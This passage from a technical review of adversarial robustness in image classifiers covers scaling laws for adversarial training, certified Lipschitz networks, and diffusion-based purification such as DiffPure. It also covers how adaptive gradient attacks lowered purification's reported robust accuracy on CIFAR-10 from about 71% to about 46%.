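The scaling law that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted accounts for the amount and quality of data, yet it predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. This is close to their estimate of human performance on the same attacked images. Whether the ceiling is a flaw of the benchmark is a separate question. Reaching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 chips, while their best model took just over $10^{21}$ FLOPs.

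The law also gives the best way to divide such a budget between model size and training data. With its published constants, a network that classifies 32 × 32 images into ten classes would have a few trillion parameters and train on tens of trillions of images.

The reason for the enormous cost is that most of the remaining loss is in the term that scale cannot reduce. For the 73.71% model, the formula gives a loss of about 0.695. The floor for images of that quality is 0.56, which leaves only about 0.13 for larger networks and more images to remove. When the budget is split in the best way, this removable part shrinks as

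$$\text{FLOPs}^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx \text{FLOPs}^{-0.12}$$

so ten times the compute removes about a quarter of it. At $10^{25}$ FLOPs, some 7,000 times what the best model took, the predicted loss is still 0.61 with images from one of the better existing generators. With perfect images it would be 0.53.

The law behind these forecasts was fitted to runs that used between about $2 \times 10^{17}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, so the $10^{30}$ figure is almost ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. The record model confirmed the law's recommendations, but its compute budget was only about six times that of the largest run.

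The choice of formula matters a lot when extrapolating this far. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas and compared their predictions at $10^{25}$ FLOPs for the same generator. The two that include a floor on loss gave losses of 0.61 and 0.63. The third, a plain power law with no floor, gave 0.50, which is lower than the floors of the other two. The ceiling on robustness is therefore partly an assumption. The assumption is reasonable, since some attacked images may have no clear right answer, but the training runs alone don't establish where the ceiling lies.

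Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that meaningful progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures rather than more scale. They also give the optimists' reply that the forecast applies only to current methods. Better settings matched the previous record with 20% less compute, and another group had already raised that record from 70.69% to 71.07% by changing the architecture. Better generators would lower the floor. But none of these savings comes close to a factor of several hundred million.

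### The demand for data

Prach and Lampert reached a similar conclusion about compute using a different kind of model, one whose robustness they could prove. They trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept the compute equal by repeating the smaller subsets more often. Each doubling of the number of distinct images added about 5 points of certified accuracy. When they kept the images fixed and increased only the compute, accuracy improved much less, and the gains shrank as compute grew.

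Architecture made little difference. After long enough training, a plain fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, even though convolutional networks do much better at ordinary image classification.

To see what the robust networks were missing, Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 components, ranked by how much they vary from image to image, and removed the 17th through the 512th. An ordinary network still classified 86% of test images correctly, but the robust network, which can't use the weak components, classified only 35% correctly. It could fit the training images using the 16 strongest components, but that didn't help it much with new images.

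It is unclear how much data would be enough to close the gap. One certified network reached 61.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If each doubling of the data added 5 points, reaching 90% would take about 50 times as many images, but the gains probably won't stay that large. On MNIST, where accuracy is already high, the gains shrink as more data is added.

Prach and Lampert also prove an upper limit on the data needed. Suppose that some classifier is robust to every L-infinity perturbation of size $\delta$, and that each of the $d$ input values lies between 0 and 1. Then

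$$n \ge 37\,\lceil 1/\delta \rceil^{d}$$

training examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy at a budget of $\delta/2$, simply by copying the label of the nearest training example. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, that is more than $10^{3700}$ images. Real images have far more structure than the theorem assumes, so the true requirement is surely much smaller, but the theorem gives no idea by how much.

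A gain of 5 points per doubling of the data is encouraging for optimists, because generated images can supply the extra data. Prach and Lampert found that the trend continued when they added such images, and they expect larger networks to become useful once there is much more data. Their evidence counts against adding only size or compute, and is consistent with the near-even split between size and data that Bartoldson and colleagues recommend.

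### Certified models and size

For years, certified models seemed a clear case where size did not help. Prach and Lampert's networks are 1-Lipschitz, meaning their Lipschitz constant is at most 1. If the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$, no perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change the answer, and checking this takes one pass through the network.

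Tight bounds are hard to get for deep networks. The usual bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, so small inaccuracies compound. If the bound on each of 20 layers is 10% too high, the product is $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$ times too high, and the perturbation size that the proof covers shrinks by the same factor. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) gives the need for tight bounds as a reason that adding capacity is hard. The paper also rules out standard attention layers, the core of the transformers that scale well elsewhere, because they have no Lipschitz bound.

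In tests of large certified models, better design sometimes outweighed size, but size still mattered. In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023), a network with a better design outperformed a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 28 times its size, on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, however, a model nine times its size outperformed it.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue that the obstacle was the amount of computation required for training. A layer keeps the bound tight if its weight matrix is orthogonal, because multiplying by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change a vector's length. An ordinary training step destroys this property, and earlier methods used slow calculations to enforce it. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation. Computing the rotation exactly is also slow, but training steps in large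 models are so small that the first few terms of a series are accurate enough. Once per epoch, a slower correction removes the accumulated error.

LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction, which mixes information from neighbouring parts of the image without any learned weights.

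With these changes, Hu and colleagues trained certified models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. They report that gains did not level off with size, and that certified accuracy was up to 8 points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models at an L2 budget of 1. Because the architecture changed as well as the size, the 8 points don't measure the effect of size alone. Still, the earlier plateau seems to have come at least partly from the training methods, which is a reason for caution about other plateaus.

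### Size without adversarial training

Adversarial training at scale takes so much compute that developers leave it out of most large vision models. Two studies seem to disagree completely about whether ordinary training makes these models robust once they are large enough.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* fits a formula to 36 vision models:

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

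Larger models usually train on more images, so data could explain some of the 13-point drop for each tenfold increase in size. But a second fit that includes both still gives 12.5 points for size and only half a point for data. The lowest rate, 10.3%, is for the largest model in DINOv2, a family of networks that learn from 142 million selected images without labels. The straight line can't continue forever, since it would fall below zero beyond about 35 billion parameters.

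*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested three DINOv2 networks of different sizes as backbones, which turn an image into a vector that other software can use. The task was to find other photographs of the same landmark by comparing vectors, and it was scored by mean average precision, which is 100% if the correct matches always come first in the ranking. The attacker had full access to the network, could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, and took 50 gradient steps to push the query photograph's vector away from its original position. MI-FGSM is a version of PGD that carries momentum from step to step. SIA averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives later processing.

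| DINOv2 backbone | Parameters | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 84.46% | 0.46% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 88.17% | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.87% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 88.91% | 0.46% | 0.65% | 1.56% |

All three networks fail almost completely, and a fourteenfold increase in size makes no practical difference. The formula from the 36 models predicts that attack success falls from about 43% to 28% across the same three sizes.

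The choice of attack explains most of the contradiction. The 36 models were tested on random shifts in colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the image, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, artistic renditions, and corruptions such as blur and noise. Many of these changes are obvious to the eye and far larger than 3/255, but none were computed using the model under test. Larger networks have usually learned more about how objects look, so they can cope with more of these changes.

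A gradient attack instead searches for the worst-case input change for one particular network. As in the linear example, this change can do far more damage than random noise of the same size. A larger network can become much more robust to random noise while remaining just as vulnerable to the worst-case change.

Even without gradients, an attacker can do much more damage than average results suggest by trying every pattern and keeping the most effective one. The 36-model study reports results for each disturbance separately. EVA02-L, a CLIP-style model, had an average attack success rate of 18.5%, but the most damaging pattern, a set of roughly half-opaque circles, succeeded on 69.8% of the images the model had classified correctly.

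The two studies also used different tasks, but this probably matters less. Belousov and colleagues also attacked the smallest DINOv2 network on image classification, and PGD reduced its accuracy from 94.89% to zero. OpenAI's CLIP had zero robust accuracy on ImageNet. The 36-model study lists gradient-based attacks as the next thing to test.

There is weak evidence that scale helps even against gradient-based attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) tested PGD attacks on two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision. Both were vulnerable, but they responded differently as the attack grew stronger, and LLaVA lost up to 36 percentage points of accuracy. The paper tentatively suggests that Llama 3.2 Vision may have been more stable because of its architecture and larger pretraining dataset. The paper compares only two models, and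 they differ in many ways, so it can't show which difference mattered.

A better argument for optimists is that size may help once another defence removes most of the perturbation. Belousov and colleagues dithered each image before it reached the network, rounding each colour channel to three brightness levels and spreading the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Under SIA, this restored mean average precision to 72.0% for ViT-S, 82.8% for ViT-B and 88.9% for ViT-L. The largest network performed as well under attack as it did on clean images with no defence. This fits the results on masks and corruptions, because dithering turns a precisely optimised change into something closer to ordinary noise, which larger networks handle better.

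However, the attacker in that comparison didn't know about the dithering. Belousov and colleagues tested attacks designed for dithering only on the smallest network, where precision fell from 72.0% to 67.6%. Those attacks also may not have been very strong, because rounding has no useful gradient and the attacker has to approximate one. In one setting the approximation worked so badly that even the undefended network classified 91.61% of the attacked images correctly. Until ViT-L is tested with a stronger adaptive attack, its 88.9% is best treated as a loose upper bound on its robustness.

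## The view that a generative model can clean the input

Dithering removes a perturbation by rounding the image's colours, which also destroys real detail. A generative model has learned what real images look like, so it should be able to remove a perturbation and keep most of the detail. Purification passes the input through such a model before an ordinary classifier sees it.

Supporters of purification value the generator's independence from the classifier. Developers train the generator only on clean images, without choosing a classifier to protect or an attack to resist. The same purifier can therefore protect a classifier already in use, with no retraining, and it should also work against unanticipated kinds of perturbation. Any good generative model will do, so defenders benefit from the large sums companies spend on image generation for other purposes. The idea also extends to other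 inputs that generative models can produce, such as speech.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each value of an image from the values before it, on clean CIFAR-10 images. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives a probability for the whole image. Perturbations of up to 8/255 consistently lowered this probability, although they were barely visible. PixelDefend therefore goes through an image one value at a time and replaces each with the most probable value within a fixed distance of the original. They reported that this raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 32% to 70%.

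Random noise also made images improbable, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy far less. Improbability therefore can't fully explain why classifiers fail on perturbed images, but PixelDefend doesn't depend on that explanation because it only requires the perturbed images to be improbable.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator $G$ turns a short vector $z$ of random numbers into an image. For each input $x$, Defense-GAN runs gradient descent from several random starting points to find the vector that minimises

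$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

and gives the classifier $G(z)$ instead of $x$. A generator that has only learned clean images should reproduce the content of the input but not the perturbation. Samangouei and colleagues tested this on small greyscale images of digits and clothes.

They also expected the search loop to make gradient attacks difficult, and PixelDefend's developers thought their purifier had too many steps for gradients to pass through. Both expectations relied on gradient masking. An attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) bypassed PixelDefend's masking and cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier using the purifier to 9%, compared with a claimed 46%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no gain over that classifier alone.

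### How DiffPure works

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) attributed such failures to the generators of the time. GANs tend to miss part of the variety in their training data, other models produced poor images, and some purifiers had too little randomness. Diffusion models seemed to solve all these problems, and they are trained to remove noise. The paper's method, DiffPure, adds noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to the classifier.

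The amount of noise depends on a time $t^*$ between 0 (none) and 1 (nothing left of the image). For an attacked image $x_a$, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, the noised image is

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z, \qquad \alpha(t^*) = \exp\left(-\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds\right)$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\beta$ is a fixed schedule that sets how fast noise comes in. On CIFAR-10 Nie and colleagues mostly used $t^* = 0.1$. With the usual schedule, in which $\beta$ rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 20, $\alpha$ is then about 0.90. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43/255 of the brightness range, more than five times the usual budget of 8/255.

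The diffusion model then works back from $t^*$ to 0 in steps of 0.001, so $t^* = 0.1$ takes 100 steps. Each step removes a little noise and adds a smaller amount of new noise. The final image goes to the classifier.

Nie and colleagues give a theorem in support of the first step. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to time $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked images. Then

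$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. Adding noise therefore always brings the two distributions closer together, until they coincide.

The theorem doesn't establish how close the clean and attacked distributions are at $t^* = 0.1$. The largest perturbation within the CIFAR-10 budget has an L2 norm of 1.74, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 on the same scale. The noised versions of a clean image and its attacked copy are therefore centred about ten standard deviations apart, and somebody who knew the perturbation could tell them apart almost every time. DiffPure also needs the denoising network to remove what is left of the perturbation, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

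Too much noise destroys the content of the image. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the original clean image $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2 + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1} + C_2\,\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The last two terms grow with $t^*$. The first term doesn't shrink, so the bound is lowest with no purification at all, and it describes only the harm that noise does. It is also loose. For CIFAR-10 at $t^* = 0.1$, the middle term alone is nearly eight times the size of the largest perturbation allowed.

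However, the experiments show the trade-off clearly. As $t^*$ grew, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best $t^*$ was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack. This slightly weakens the claim that purification assumes nothing about the attacker, because someone must choose the noise level, and larger perturbations need more noise.

### DiffPure's original results

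An adaptive attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through all the denoising steps, but storing every intermediate result would take too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead computed the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the steps, which uses a fixed amount of memory. Because DiffPure is random, they also averaged gradients over 20 runs. They ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the one for random defences, and reported the lower accuracy.

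The table compares DiffPure with the best earlier defence tested on the same kind of classifier. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the earlier defences used adversarial training. For CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, the classifiers had to detect glasses or smiles. The earlier defence there was a purifier built on StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces.

| Test | Classifier | Clean accuracy with DiffPure | Robust accuracy with DiffPure | Best earlier robust accuracy |
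|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | DeiT-S (a small vision transformer) | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |
| CelebA-HQ glasses, L-infinity 16/255 | Attribute classifier | 93.77% | 90.63% | 75.00% |
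| CelebA-HQ smiling, L-infinity 16/255 | Attribute classifier | 87.62% | 59.12% | 40.40% |

In 2022 these were remarkable results for a defence with no adversarial training, though stronger attacks later lowered them. The results were uncertain even then, because most of the robust accuracies come from 512 test images, which gives a standard error of about two points. The 0.26-point lead in the second row is too small to show a real difference.

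The CelebA-HQ figures also come from a weaker attack, which approximates the purifier's gradient instead of computing it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.40% under this attack and 70.64% under AutoAttack at the same noise level. The CelebA-HQ figures would probably have been lower under an attack that used the full gradient.

When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness by denoising with a deterministic version of the same diffusion model, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy dropped to 39.86%. They suggest that randomness itself makes the defence more robust. It may instead mainly make the gradients harder to estimate, in which case an attacker who put more effort into estimating them could remove much of the advantage.

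Purification worked very well against attackers who didn't know about it. Perturbations computed on the classifier alone reduced its accuracy to zero, but when DiffPure purified these images first, the classifier got 89.58% of them right, about as many as without an attack.

### Attacks that adversarial training had not seen

The strongest argument for purification over adversarial training is its performance against attacks that differ in kind from those used in training. Nie and colleagues compared the defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier. The spatial attack in the last column shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing their brightness.

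| Defence | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on the spatial attack | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Each adversarially trained model did best on the attack it was trained against and much worse on the others. DiffPure, using a single noise level, beat all three models on every attack. But the adversarially trained models were small by later standards. The robustness of the much larger ViT-g did extend from L-infinity to L2 attacks, so poor transfer may be partly due to small model size.

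Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested purification on attacks that change an image's frequency content. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, from broad gradations of brightness to fine texture, and the attacker changes the strength or position of these waves. The resulting distortion was mostly in the fine texture against ResNet-50 and mostly in coarser patterns against two transformer models. Coarse patterns could be a problem for purification because noise erases fine detail first, but Amerehi and Healy found large gains for all three classifiers. However, they seem to have computed the perturbations on the classifier alone, a condition under which DiffPure had already done very well.

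### Certified robustness by denoising

DiffPure's robust accuracy is only an upper bound. For small L2 perturbations, a closely related method gives a guarantee that no attack can break. It builds on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\left(f(x+z)=c\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

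where $f$ is the underlying classifier and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) contains a proof that the vote cannot change within an L2 radius of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability of the winning class, $p_B$ that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Since $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$, the radius is at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.9, that gives

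$$R = 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64.$$

The worst case for such a classifier is a perturbation that points straight at a flat decision boundary. A perturbation of size $\|\delta\|_2$ then lowers the top class's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. In the example, a perturbation of size 0.64 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5, where another class could tie with it. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate a lower bound from thousands of noisy copies of the input, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

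Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so smoothing originally required special training. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) removed this requirement by putting a custom-trained denoiser in front of the classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser becomes part of $f$, and the proof makes no assumptions about how $f$ works. The method reached a certified accuracy of 33% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, well below what specially trained classifiers achieved.

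Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a published diffusion model. They only had to find the time at which the model's noise matches the smoothing noise, by solving $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Without training anything, they reached 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method of any kind. The table gives their ImageNet results for three noise levels.

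| Noise $\sigma$ | No perturbation | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 | L2 1.5 | L2 2.0 | L2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros arise because Carlini and colleagues sampled only 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image. Even if the classifier gives the same answer for every copy, the largest radius that can be certified at the usual 99.9% confidence is about $3.2\,\sigma$, or 0.8 for the lowest noise level. Certifying a larger radius takes more noise, which lowers accuracy at smaller radii. At a radius of 3, the method had lower certified accuracy than specially trained classifiers, the best of which reached 23.4%.

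These radii are small compared with the budgets in most attack tests. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph allows an L2 change of up to 6.1, about twelve times the radius at which the method certifies 71.1%. The certificates therefore can't confirm DiffPure's results in the L-infinity tests.

Unlike DiffPure, the certified method estimates the whole clean image in a single denoising step. The result is blurry but mostly faithful. Repeated denoising gives sharper images, but Carlini and colleagues found that the added details were often wrong and sometimes changed what the picture showed. They attribute this to the fresh noise added at each step, which destroys information about the original. A deterministic method with 18 steps did better than a single step, raising a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8% at $\sigma = 1$.

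### Whether a better generator purifies better

If purification depends on how well the generator models real images, it should improve as generators do. The strongest support comes from an experiment by Carlini and colleagues, who trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10, varying only the noise levels used in training. They then added noise of 0.5 to test images, denoised them and measured the accuracy of an unchanged classifier. With a denoiser trained only on that noise level, accuracy was 60.1%. Training on three levels raised it to 68.1%, and training on the full range used for ordinary diffusion models raised it to 72.3%. Training for the wider task of image generation thus improved denoising even at a single noise level.

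Comparisons between different generators are harder to interpret because the classifier can also matter a great deal. An earlier attempt to use a diffusion model for certification reached only 41% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues think the diffusion models of the time weren't good enough. But on CIFAR-10, with the same diffusion model and a radius of 0.5, a WideResNet had a certified accuracy of 55.7% and a vision transformer 63.0%. The WideResNet reached 63.8% after a little extra training on denoised images, so much of its weakness came from the mismatch between those images and its original training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also addresses this mismatch.

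How a defence uses its generator can matter more than the generator's quality. In the CelebA-HQ test for glasses, Nie and colleagues tried StyleGAN2 with three methods of finding the generated face closest to the input, and robust accuracy was 10.8%, 26.4% and 75.0%.

None of these experiments varies the size of the generator alone. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 50 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and one with 552 million for ImageNet, but they didn't compare sizes on the same images. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (Mei, Dong and Xu, 2025) argues that shrinking the network or cutting the number of steps harms image quality so much that purification stops working.

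They trained a diffusion model to turn each input into one of a few fixed patterns, one for each class, instead of a realistic image, and took the class of the closest pattern as the answer. This let them cut the network from 237 million to 9.4 million parameters, and they report better robustness than DiffPure under the approximate-gradient attack. If that result holds under stronger attacks, much of a large generator's capacity goes into detail that robust classification doesn't need.

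Purification can also make an image more realistic without making it more faithful to the original. Park, Park and colleagues, in *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, point out that purified images often differ more from the original than the attacked images did. They argue that this happens because the diffusion model has only learned to denoise clean images with noise added, so a perturbation can send it in the wrong direction. They enlarge the image with a super-resolution network, which fills in fine detail, then shrink it back and run the usual purification. This restored fine features that more diffusion steps couldn't recover, and they report higher clean and robust accuracy.

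Even a perfect generator can only produce a plausible image that fits the noised input, and with enough noise, plausible images of several classes fit equally well. Better generators can reduce avoidable errors, but they can't recover information that the noise has destroyed.

### Harm to clean images and compute

A defender doesn't know which inputs an attacker has changed, so the purifier has to process every input. Amerehi and Healy found that purification lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 8.62% for ResNet-50 and by 5.60% and 6.79% for the two transformers. They found this loss smaller than the loss from adversarial training, and they note that earlier work usually left it out. Park and colleagues show clean photographs in which purification distorted textures or made the main object disappear. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models are sensitive to colour,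 so DiffPure can't defend against corruptions that change an image's colours.

The amount of computation is a far more serious problem. Mei and colleagues count 14.26 trillion FLOPs for DiffPure to process one image, nearly 13,000 times the 1.12 billion for ResNet-18, a small standard classifier. Nie and colleagues report that classifying a single CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without purification and 10.56 seconds with it. For an ImageNet photograph, the time rose from 0.062 to 17.14 seconds. The time grows in proportion to $t^*$, so stronger noise also makes the defence slower. Nie and colleagues conclude that DiffPure is unsuitable for real-time use.

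Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute, but developers do it only once. DiffPure uses 14.26 trillion FLOPs per image, so after about 70 million images it would have used as much compute as it took to train Bartoldson and colleagues' record CIFAR-10 model, not counting the training of the diffusion model.

Denoising in one step takes much less compute per pass, but a certificate needs many passes. Carlini and colleagues could denoise and classify 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on one A100 chip. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify it, which takes about two minutes at that speed.

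Purification is also hard to test because it takes so much computation. An attack with 100 steps that averages over 20 random runs has to purify each image 2,000 times. At the speed Nie and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, that would take almost six hours per image if the runs went one at a time, not counting the time to compute gradients. They used only 512 test images for this reason. Earlier work on purification had avoided this computation by using black-box attacks or approximate gradients.

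## The view that purification's gains were overstated

In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported that a CIFAR-10 classifier behind DiffPure had 70.64% robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Two later teams used different attacks on the same defence, at the same budget, and found about 46%. Critics of purification conclude that much of the original figure came from DiffPure being hard to attack with gradients, and that many perturbations can still fool the classifier behind it.

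### Why purifiers are hard to attack

An attacker with full knowledge needs the gradient of the loss through the classifier and the whole purifier. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three obstacles. First, DiffPure calls a deep network a hundred or more times in a row, so the gradient passes through thousands of layers. If every denoising step shrank it by 5%, only 0.6% would be left after 100 steps, and if every step enlarged it by 5%, it would grow about 130-fold. Second, ordinary gradient computation stores the output of every layer, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Third, the purifier draws new noise on every run, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.

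Each obstacle can cause gradient masking, for which attackers have had two standard countermeasures since 2018. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is for purifiers with no usable gradient. The attacker runs the purifier $f$ normally in the forward pass, but treats it as a simple function, usually one that changes nothing, in the backward pass:

$$\nabla_x L(g(f(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(g(z), y)\big|_{z=f(x)}$$

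Here $g$ is the classifier and $y$ the correct label. Expectation over transformation (EOT) is for random defences. The attacker averages the gradient over $K$ runs with different noise draws $\xi_k$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[L(g(f_\xi(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(g(f_{\xi_k}(x)), y)$$

BPDA defeated the first generation of purifiers. A 2018 attack based on it left PixelDefend with 9% robust accuracy. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) lists 15% robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT for a 2019 purifier that hides and reconstructs parts of the image. DiffPure keeps about 81% under the same attack, so it looked excellent on the test that had defeated earlier purifiers.

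BPDA relies on the purified image being close to the input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how different purifiers change a clean photograph. Blurring filters and JPEG compression left it nearly unchanged, while diffusion models altered its structure considerably. BPDA perturbations fooled a classifier on 77.6% of images behind a simple averaging filter, but on only 15.8% behind DiffPure.

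### From 70.64% to 45.83%

Nie and colleagues already used a stronger attack than BPDA. They ran AutoAttack with gradients computed by the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the denoising steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) changed both the gradient method and the attack.

Lee and Kim distrusted the adjoint method because its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Their alternative, the surrogate process, removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The shorter chain fits in memory, so the attacker can compute its gradient directly and use it against the full-length purifier. They also replaced AutoAttack with 200 steps of PGD, averaging each gradient over 20 noise draws. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy for each combination. The top-left figure is from Nie and colleagues, and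 the rest are from Lee and Kim.

| Gradients | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate process | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Switching from AutoAttack to PGD and replacing the adjoint gradients with better ones together lowered accuracy by almost 24 points. The better gradients lowered it by only 7 points when used with AutoAttack, and PGD was a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack when both used adjoint gradients. AutoAttack's weakness likely arises because its PGD versions halve their step size when the loss stops rising, which is hard to judge when the loss changes randomly from run to run.

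Other purifiers lost even more robust accuracy. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers its output towards the input to preserve the content, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. Nguyen and colleagues think the steering also restores the perturbation. DISCO, which uses no diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero. Adding SODEF, which also uses no diffusion model, lowered the classifier's robust accuracy from 53.69% to 49.28%.

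*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) then removed the approximation in the gradients. It used gradient checkpointing, which saves only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This takes more computation but gives the full gradient of the original 100-step purifier. The attack used 200 PGD steps and 20 noise draws per step, which required 4,000 purifications per image, or about two million for the 512 test images. Robust accuracy was 45.83%. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so the attack seems to have reached its limit.

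The drop from 46.84% to 45.83% understates what full gradients added, because the two figures come from different classifiers. Lee and Kim measured 46.84% on WideResNet-28-10, while Li and colleagues compare their 45.83% with figures for the larger WideResNet-70-16. For that larger classifier, Nie and colleagues had published 71.29% and Lee and Kim had measured 51.13%, so the newer attack lowered accuracy by another 5.3 points.

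Li and colleagues also tested a deterministic denoiser, which adds noise to the input at the start but none during denoising. Nie and colleagues had found that such a version had about 30 points less robust accuracy than the random original. Under the stronger attack, the deterministic version reached 41.21%, compared with 45.83% for the random one. Adding noise during denoising therefore seemed to raise robust accuracy by about 30 points against a weak attack but only about 5 against a strong one.

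DiffAttack addresses the length of the chain in a different way. The purifier passes through a series of increasingly noisy images $x_t$ on the way out and through less and less noisy images $x'_t$ on the way back. Kang and colleagues add a term to the attacker's loss that pushes each pair apart:

$$L_{\text{dev}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\alpha(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\right]$$

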